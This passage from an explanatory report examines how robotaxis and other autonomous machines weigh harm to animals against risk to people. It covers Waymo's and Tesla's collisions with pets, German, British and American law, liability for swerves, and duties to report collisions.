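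By a rough calculation, the car would have stopped before it reached the child if it had approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same point. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes as much road as stopping from about 16 mph. By the same estimate, even the human driver in Waymo's model, who reacts more slowly, would have stopped in time from about 9 mph.

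The same objection applies to the dog. A car passing parked vehicles at 15 mph needs less than half the braking distance that it needs at 23 mph. Driving that slowly past every parked vehicle in a city would be a large sacrifice to protect dogs, and passengers might not accept it. But the company chose the speed, so a simulation that assumes that speed can't prove the death was unavoidable.

The model is even less useful for a case like KitKat's. It tests how quickly a driver reacts, but the car was stationary, so saving the cat didn't require quick reactions. A human driver's advantage would probably have been understanding why someone was crouching by the wheel.

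### Tesla's night hours

Tesla's robotaxis are the clearest example of a company describing its opening hours as protection for animals. The service began in Austin in June 2025, running from 6 a.m. to midnight, and Tesla later moved closing time to 10 p.m. On 3 October 2026, Elon Musk announced that closing time would move to 11 p.m. In *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, Potter quotes Musk's explanation of the main remaining problem: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark."

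*Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin* (Rockweew, 2026) reports that Tesla extended the hours again two weeks later, to midnight. That restored the service's original hours. Potter quotes no figure from Musk for how often the cars would miss a kitten, so outsiders can't tell whether the software had improved or Tesla had decided to accept more risk.

Suspending robotaxi service at night could protect many animals. Of twelve Waymo animal collisions with known times, eight happened between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., four of them after midnight. The twelve may not be typical, and Waymo's cars may do much of their driving late in the evening. Still, the pattern suggests that the hour from 10 to 11 p.m. matters as well as the middle of the night.

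Closing early may do more than inconvenience riders. Somebody who can't get a robotaxi at 1 a.m. may drive home drunk or ride with a tired driver. If Tesla's cars were as safe for people as Waymo's seem to be, closing early to protect kittens would put some people at greater risk, and strict human priority would forbid it. But Tesla's cars have trouble detecting things in the dark, which is also a reason to doubt that they are that safe for people at night.

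There is also reason to doubt that Tesla limits its hours only to protect pets. Pet safety is a much more appealing reason to close at night than a general weakness in the dark. A camera that cannot pick out a grey kitten may also struggle to detect a person in dark clothes lying in the road. Potter reports that NHTSA is investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility while Full Self-Driving was in use.

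Musk says cameras can see very well in the dark if AI processes the light they collect. Lambert (2026) replies in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* that lidar and radar already handle pets that are hard to see, and that Tesla removed its radar in 2021. Lambert is probably right about a kitten in the road ahead, because lidar supplies its own light and doesn't depend on the contrast between grey fur and grey tarmac. But the car that killed KitKat had lidar, which didn't help once the cat was under the car.

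*Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’* (Price, 2026) reports that Musk made the accusation later in October, while promoting an update meant to detect animals at night. *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (Ghanamma, 2026) quotes his partial concession that Waymo might have "made some improvements". The number of collisions can't support a comparison between the two companies, because Waymo has more than 4,000 driverless cars and Tesla had about 300 in Austin, where they stayed off the road during the hours when many of Waymo's collisions happened.

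In September 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin also struck a dog that had run into the road, according to *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites Tesla's federal report. The dog ran off and seemed unhurt.

### Public anger and political demands

KitKat's neighbours covered a tree outside the shop with candles, flowers and messages, and within days the story was national news. People were angry about the death of the cat, whom many knew by name, and about who had allowed the cars onto the street. At a rally on 4 November 2025, a union officer spoke about drivers' jobs, a campaigner spoke about underfunded buses and trains, and a bar owner said nobody in the neighbourhood had consented to the technology.

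On the day KitKat died, an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death caused by a robot. She said it would, and that the challenge was to hold companies to a high enough standard of safety. Her view is defensible for a technology that reduces deaths overall, but it sounded callous next to the news about the cat, which made things worse for Waymo.

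Jackie Fielder, who represents the area on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, proposed a resolution asking California to let voters in each county decide whether robotaxis may operate there. Companies need permits only from the state, and lawmakers had withdrawn a 2024 bill to give cities more control (KQED, 2025). Critics of that bill feared a patchwork of local rules that could stop a robotaxi from crossing one town to reach the next. Fielder hoped that deciding by county would reduce this problem, because California has far fewer counties than cities.

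None of the experts Mission Local consulted supported Fielder's proposal. Cummings wants Waymo to be much more open about its training data and remote operators, but called county-by-county bans a "bureaucratic nightmare". Cummings would instead let counties ask for robotaxis to stay out of particular places, such as areas with many homeless encampments. Counties could use the same power to keep robotaxis away from a lake in nesting season, as Avride did voluntarily in Austin.

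Defenders of robotaxis point out that human drivers often kill pets, and killed at least a dozen pedestrians in San Francisco in 2025. Eskenazi dismisses this as "whataboutism". A ban on robotaxis would put more people back in human-driven cars, which injure pedestrians more often and might kill just as many cats. But a company should still fix a known fault even if its cars are safer on average, especially when it can fix every car at once.

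KitKat's owner, Mike Zeidan, asked for more sensors underneath the cars, a more modest measure than a ban, and pointed out that a child could have been in front. Waymo promised a donation to an animal rights organisation, which may help other animals but does not protect cats that crawl under its cars.

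## What the law requires and who pays

Germany requires the software of driverless cars to put human life first when some harm is unavoidable. British and American law has no such ranking and mostly compares the car with a good human driver. In all three countries, a company whose car seriously injures a cyclist may owe a lot of money. If the car kills a dog, the company usually owes no more than the dog's price or a vet's bill, and if it kills a hedgehog, the company usually owes nothing. A company that only wanted to limit its legal costs would therefore have little reason to protect pets and almost none to protect wild animals.

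### The German ranking

The ranking of people above animals and property comes from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a group of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, carmakers and others appointed by the German transport minister. Its Rule 7 gives human life top priority when danger is unavoidable, and requires cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents personal injury. Under Rule 8, no one can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question, because such choices depend too much on the situation. Rule 9 forbids cars from distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against each other, although programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable.

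In a short section on animals, the commission argues that sentience makes them worthy of protection, though not of the same status as people. If personal injury "can be ruled out", protecting "highly developed" animals should always come before avoiding simple, calculable damage to property. A car should therefore scrape a parked van to avoid a dog, as long as nobody could be hurt. The ranking that Gerdes and Thornton used would lead the car to hit the dog instead. The commission doesn't define "highly developed", so a designer can't tell whether the term covers a hedgehog or a crow.

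In 2021, Germany turned part of this into law. The current text is in Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the Road Traffic Act, which parliament last amended in May 2026. Section 1e requires every driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its design aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes account of their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
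- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weigh them by personal characteristics.

Section 1e doesn't mention animals. They come under the second condition, as one interest among many, and the Act ranks only human life. Read alone, it doesn't settle whether a car should hit a dog or a parked van, or whether a dog's life matters more than a person's sprained wrist. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill that introduced section 1e, cites the commission's rule 7 in its explanatory reasons, so a court could use that rule to put the person's wrist first. The government also argues that no law can cover every dilemma in advance, and that an abstract rule gives programmers a better framework.

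Manufacturers must follow the ranking. Before a driverless car can get an operating permit, its maker must make a binding declaration that the car meets the conditions in section 1e.

### When the risk to people is tiny

Read literally, Rule 7 is close to strict human priority, but it is unclear how it applies to very small risks. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2019) points out that crash software chooses between probabilities, and usually has to limit injuries or property damage rather than choose between lives. The German rules mostly describe outcomes as if they were certain. If braking hard for a dog adds a one-in-a-billion risk of injuring the driver behind, it is hard to say whether braking gently instead "prevents" an injury.

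The wording of the Act gives some support to hard braking. The second condition applies when *harm* to one interest or another is unavoidable, while the third, which concerns only human lives, applies when *danger* is unavoidable. If lawmakers chose these words deliberately, a remote danger to the driver behind does not trigger the ranking. But the government's reasons repeat both words without explaining the difference, so the difference may be unintended.

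The commission's section on animals suggests a stricter reading, because it protects animals only if personal injury can be ruled out. Injury can almost never be strictly ruled out on a public road, so a literal reading would let a car hit a dog even to avoid scratching its bumper. The commission almost certainly did not mean this, since it accepts small risks elsewhere. It allows automated driving that is safer on balance than human driving, and it writes that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom" when discussing whether drivers may override their cars.

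German road rules forbid drivers from braking hard in front of another vehicle without a compelling reason, and courts have often decided that a small animal is not one. Driverless cars have to obey the same rules. If another vehicle is close behind, a dog large enough to damage the car might therefore justify hard braking, while a squirrel would not.

The most sensible reading of the law is that a car must put people first whenever the danger to them is real, and may otherwise protect the animal. The law doesn't set a threshold for that danger, so a manufacturer has to choose one and defend it if somebody is hurt.

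Section 1e also gives programmers some legal protection they might otherwise lack. A driver who runs over a flock of sheep to save a child can plead necessity under German criminal law, which requires a present danger. Mitsch (2018), in *Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, argues that this defence doesn't fit a programmer, because no danger is present when the programmer writes the code. The code creates the danger for whoever the car steers towards. Mitsch discusses harm to people, but the same timing problem arises with sheep. A programmer whose car hits the sheep to save the child can now rely on section 1e instead.

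### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft of ten principles, on which the public could comment until 9 September. A minister expects the full system by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

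A careful and competent driver is better than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show reliably whether a car has met such a target, and collision figures become available only after the government has had to decide whether to allow the car. The draft instead describes behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

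None of the ten principles mentions animals, but the first requires cars to follow the Highway Code. Under Rule 214, drivers should pass animals slowly, give them plenty of room and be ready to stop. British law therefore gives definite guidance on everyday trade-offs, at least for animals a driver can see. The third principle, on responding to hazards, would also cover a loose horse, but probably not a hedgehog.

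The sixth principle requires cars to try to minimise risk to occupants and other road users, and to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". A fleet that braked hard for every squirrel might put motorcyclists behind it in more danger. The word "disproportionate" implies that a small increase can be acceptable, which fits a risk threshold better than a strict priority for humans. But "minimise", taken literally, would forbid even a tiny increase for an animal's sake, and the draft doesn't explain how to reconcile the two requirements.

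A company also couldn't defend a dangerous swerve merely by showing that many drivers swerve for dogs. The tenth principle limits comparisons with people to drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obeying the rules. The company would need to show that such a driver would have swerved too, and the official advice to brake in a straight line would count against that argument.

### How a rule becomes evidence

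No US federal law ranks people and animals in a crash. State traffic law governs how the car drives, and tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm, determines who pays. Courts therefore tend to examine a company's rule for such crashes only after somebody has been hurt. This lets them consider the details of each crash but gives engineers little guidance in advance, and two juries may judge the same rule differently.

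The injured person's lawyers must first find out why the car moved as it did. In an American lawsuit, they can demand relevant documents, test results and sometimes source code, although a judge may restrict access to protect trade secrets. A table of penalties, a limit on added risk or a list of training rewards could show how the software accounted for the dog.

A car that runs on a neural network may have no such table. An expert could instead rerun the crash in a simulator, with and without the dog, to check whether the software was reacting to it. The expert could then use simulations like those described earlier to estimate how much danger to the cyclist the software would allow to avoid the dog.

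Section 1g of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the keeper of a driverless car, usually the company that runs it, to store data about accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. Someone with a claim can demand the data needed to pursue it. The list includes speed, acceleration, position, weather and software version, but it doesn't mention camera images, the label the software gave an animal or the scores it gave the possible movements. An injured cyclist could therefore prove that the car swerved, and how sharply, but still be unable to prove why.

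### A swerve that injures a cyclist

Suppose a robotaxi swerves around a loose dog and seriously injures a cyclist who has done nothing wrong. As in the earlier numerical example, swerving was eight times as likely as hard braking to seriously injure someone, but much less likely to kill the dog.

The cyclist can claim compensation most easily under strict liability, which doesn't require anyone to have been at fault. Under section 7 of the German Act, the keeper must pay for injuries that the car causes in operation, unless the cause was force majeure. A dog in the road almost certainly wouldn't qualify. The keeper pays whether the planner used strict human priority, weighted harm or a risk threshold. The limit is €10 million per accident, twice the limit for an ordinary car. If the dog's owner is also liable, section 17 divides the cost according to how far the car and the dog each caused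 the accident.

Britain has a similar system. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of an automated vehicle pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. However, Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the government had not yet listed any vehicle under the Act.

The planner's rule matters more when the cyclist, or an insurer that has already paid, sues the manufacturer. In Germany, such a claim can rest on product liability or general tort law, which *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge* (Schwartz, 2025) covers along with the Road Traffic Act. In the United States, the cyclist would normally have to prove negligence or a defect.

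Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this in 1947 as a formula, under which someone is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Here the precaution is to brake hard instead of swerving, and its burden is the extra danger to the dog. In the earlier example, that danger outweighed the benefit to people only if a dog counted for more than 0.007 of a serious injury. If an injury costs $1 million, swerving is therefore negligent unless the dog is worth more than $7,000. Juries rarely do such arithmetic, and many jurors would refuse to put any price on the cyclist's safety, but the formula shows that negligence law can itself involve weighing harms.

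A maker can be liable for a design defect, which is a fault in a product's design rather than in how one unit was made. In many American states, the cyclist has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. That is easy if the same car could have run software that braked in its lane. California also lets claimants succeed by showing that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, and few people expect a car to steer towards a cyclist to save a dog.

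If the planner used strict human priority, it should have braked, so the swerve must have been an error. The software may have missed the cyclist or mistaken the dog for a child. The cyclist's lawyers could argue that the car broke its maker's own rule, that the engineers were negligent in testing it, or that its perception software was defective. The maker's best defence would be that the dog looked like a child, since a careful driver who was unsure might also have swerved.

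If the planner used weighted harm and counted the dog as 0.01 of a serious injury, it swerved as its designers intended. The lawyers would then argue that choosing this weight was negligent and made the design defective. At $1 million per serious injury, the company valued the dog at $10,000, which is more than the $7,000 needed to justify the swerve under Hand's formula. The company could therefore pass the formula using its own figures, but a court might use the dog's market price instead. The cyclist could also object to having borne the risk without any benefit.

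If the planner used a risk threshold, the result would depend on where the company set the limit. In the earlier example, the limit was 0.1 percentage points of added risk compared with gentle braking, and swerving added 0.39. That planner would not have swerved unless it had badly underestimated the danger, so the case would concern an error, as under strict human priority. If the limit had been 0.5 points, the swerve would have been allowed, and the lawyers would argue that the limit itself was negligent or defective. A low limit is easier to defend than a weight, because the maker can compare it with the risks that careful drivers impose on cyclists every day.

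### Written weights in court

A written weight or limit can help a manufacturer show that its engineers considered the danger, compared alternatives and had reasons for their choice. The German ethics commission compares collision-avoidance software with airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills somebody, the death is still wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything people could reasonably expect to minimise such risks. Good records are probably the best way to prove that it did.

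The same records can also make a jury angry. In 1981, a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over the fuel tank of its Pinto car. The court criticised the company for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits." A carmaker that gave weight to a dog's safety would have a kinder motive than saving money, but the cyclist's lawyer could still tell the jury that the company had decided how much harm to dogs would justify seriously injuring a person.

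The company can't avoid this problem by leaving the weight its car gives to protecting animals out of its files, because an expert may be able to work it out from the car's behaviour. The company would then have to defend a weight it had never thought about. It would do better to record a low limit on the added risk to people, along with the reasons and tests behind it. That record would show that the company had decided in advance how much risk to accept to protect an animal, and had set the limit well below the point of seriously endangering anyone.

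### What a pet's owner can recover

A company faces much less legal risk if its car hits a dog than if it hits a person. Courts in most countries treat a pet as property when they award compensation. Section 90a of the German Civil Code states that animals are not things, but applies the rules about things to them unless another law says otherwise. A dog's owner can therefore claim under section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act much as if the car had damaged a bicycle.

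In German law, the main difference between injuring an animal and damaging an object is in vets' bills. A court may refuse to make someone pay ten times an old bicycle's value to repair it, but an animal's medical costs aren't considered excessive merely because they far exceed its price. In 2015, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted €3,000 for treating a mixed-breed dog with almost no market value. But in 2012, it refused damages for shock to an owner whose Labrador had been run over by a tractor. The Road Traffic Act compensates relatives for grief only when a person dies.

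The owner may receive less if the dog was loose, because the Act takes account of any fault by whoever was in control of the dog and of how far the animal itself caused the accident. The keeper of the car may owe nothing if the accident was unavoidable. German courts decide this by asking how an ideal driver would have reacted and whether he or she would have got into the situation at all. The second question includes the car's earlier speed, which Waymo's simulations apparently left out.

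The ranking in section 1e doesn't determine who pays for the dog. If a car rightly brakes gently to protect the driver behind and kills the dog as a result, the car's keeper could still owe the dog's owner compensation, because liability under section 7 doesn't depend on whether the car did anything wrong. This seems fair, since the company profits from putting the car on the road and the dog's owner doesn't.

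American courts usually award the pet's market value, which may be very little for an old mixed-breed dog. Some, including courts in California, also let owners recover reasonable vets' bills that exceed that value. Owners can seldom recover anything for grief after an accident. In 2025, however, a Brooklyn judge allowed a woman to seek damages for emotional distress after a driver killed the dog she was walking on a lead. The judge did so partly because she had been in danger herself, so the decision wouldn't help an owner who was at home.

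If a company expects to pay $3,000 for a dead dog and $1 million for a person's serious injury, it has a financial reason to give the dog 0.003 times the weight of the injury, because that minimises its expected payments. In the earlier example, that weight is enough for hard braking but not for swerving. The same calculation gives a stray dog no weight, although a stray can suffer just as much as a pet.

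### Why wild animals have no claimant

Wild animals can't sue when a car hits them. Under German law, nobody owns a wild animal while it is free, so a car that kills a hedgehog damages nobody's property. American states generally hold wildlife in trust for the public and can punish poachers, but they rarely seek compensation for an animal killed by accident on a road.

Cruelty laws don't cover these harms well either, since they mostly deal with people who deliberately hurt animals or neglect animals in their care. An engineer who leaves hedgehogs out of the training data does neither, even if thousands die as a result. Conservation laws can forbid killing protected species, but prosecutors would have trouble proving that a particular design choice caused a particular death.

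Regulators can protect wild animals more effectively than lawsuits can, because they can act without a claimant and before an animal is killed. They can require detection tests before a product goes on sale, restrict where cars drive in the nesting season, or ban mowing at night, as some German cities do. But somebody has to care enough about the animals to pass the rule.

### The new European product law

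The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and it treats software as a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a bad update, or for failing to supply a necessary safety update, while it still controls the software. If an update raised the weight that a car's software gives to dogs and the car then swerved into a cyclist, the manufacturer couldn't escape liability by showing that the car had been safe when it left the factory.

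The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect when the claimant shows that one is likely. This should help people injured by cars that use a neural network to make decisions. The company can still try to disprove the presumption, so it has another reason to keep good records.

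People can claim for death, injury and damage to private property. Pets will presumably count as property wherever national law treats them that way. The old directive excluded property damage below €500, which ruled out many vets' bills, but the new one has no minimum. The new directive doesn't cover property that people use only for work, so a farmer couldn't use it to claim for a flock of sheep. It also doesn't cover harm to a wild animal such as a hedgehog, because the animal has no owner.

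These changes may matter more in homes and gardens than on roads. In Germany, the keeper of a car is already strictly liable for harm it causes. The Road Traffic Act excludes vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h, unless they are autonomous road vehicles, so robot mowers are probably excluded. If a neighbour's mower injures a cat, the cat's owner may have to prove either that the neighbour was careless or that the mower was defective. If the mower belongs to the cat's own family, only a claim that it was defective makes sense.

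A mower is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Cats are common in gardens, so manufacturers should expect mowers to encounter them. The trials by Rasmussen and colleagues could help a pet owner argue that manufacturers knew their mowers had trouble detecting small animals. The manufacturer would probably reply that it had warned buyers to keep pets indoors while the mower was running. That warning might be enough if the mower injured the family's own cat, but probably not if it injured a neighbour's, because the neighbour never saw the warning.

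A home robot that stopped suddenly for a cat could spill hot oil on a child. The child's family could argue that a safer robot would have covered the pan, and the maker would find it hard to defend a rule that protected the cat from a bump but left the child with a serious burn.

The directive excuses a manufacturer if the defect results from complying with legal requirements. A German carmaker might use this defence if its car hit a dog because section 1e required the car to protect a person. The defence is unlikely to work where the law leaves the choice open, as it does for very small risks.

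### Stopping and reporting without a driver

Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 requires a driver whose vehicle injures a dog to stop and give their details to anyone with good reason to ask. A driver who hasn't given their details must report the accident to the police. The same rules cover horses, cattle, donkeys, mules, sheep, pigs and goats, but not cats or wild animals. New York's law covers cats and also requires drivers to take reasonable steps to get the animal help. In California, a driver who damages property must stop and try to notify the owner, which can apply to pets.

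These laws assume that a driver can notice the collision, get out and look for the owner. With an empty robotaxi, someone at the company would have to review the video, contact the police or an animal rescue service, and make the car wait if that was safe.

German law partly assigns these jobs. Section 1f of the Road Traffic Act requires the keeper to make arrangements for obeying traffic rules that don't concern driving itself. A remote supervisor must contact the passengers and take any necessary safety measures when the car brings itself to a safe stop because of a problem. Neither duty specifically mentions injured animals, and both depend on the company finding out that something has happened. The duty to store accident data has the same weakness, because a car that doesn't detect hitting a cat may not save the record.

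Lawmakers could deal with this by placing the duty on the company, starting when the car's data or an employee's information gives good reason to suspect a collision. A passenger's complaint about a bump would then be enough to require the company to check the video. The company should report the animal's location at once, since a report the next day would be too late to help the animal.

California has already moved another duty from the driver to the company. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced that police could cite companies for their cars' moving violations. The state approved the rules on 28 April 2026 and based part of them on Assembly Bill 1777, according to Zhou (2026), in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The rules took effect on 1 July. Officers can now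 issue a "notice of AV noncompliance", which holds the manufacturer responsible when the car has no driver, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

The manufacturer has to pass the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. A manufacturer that doesn't may lose its permit, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026). The department then investigates and decides what the company must fix. It can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company can't fix the problem, The Washington Times (2026) reports. This process could do much more good than a fine for one driver when a fault affects a whole fleet.

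The rules help animals only when a car also breaks a traffic law. Hitting a cat is not in itself a moving violation, so an officer would need another ground, such as driving too fast for the conditions. California also forbids starting a stopped vehicle until it can move with reasonable safety. If the new system had existed when KitKat died, an officer might have cited that rule, though the case would have been stronger if somebody was still crouching beside the car than if the cat was alone. Zhou reports that companies must also answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. An officer who saw an animal crawl under a robotaxi could therefore ask the company to keep the car still, but a bystander would have to make an ordinary call, which might not get through in time.
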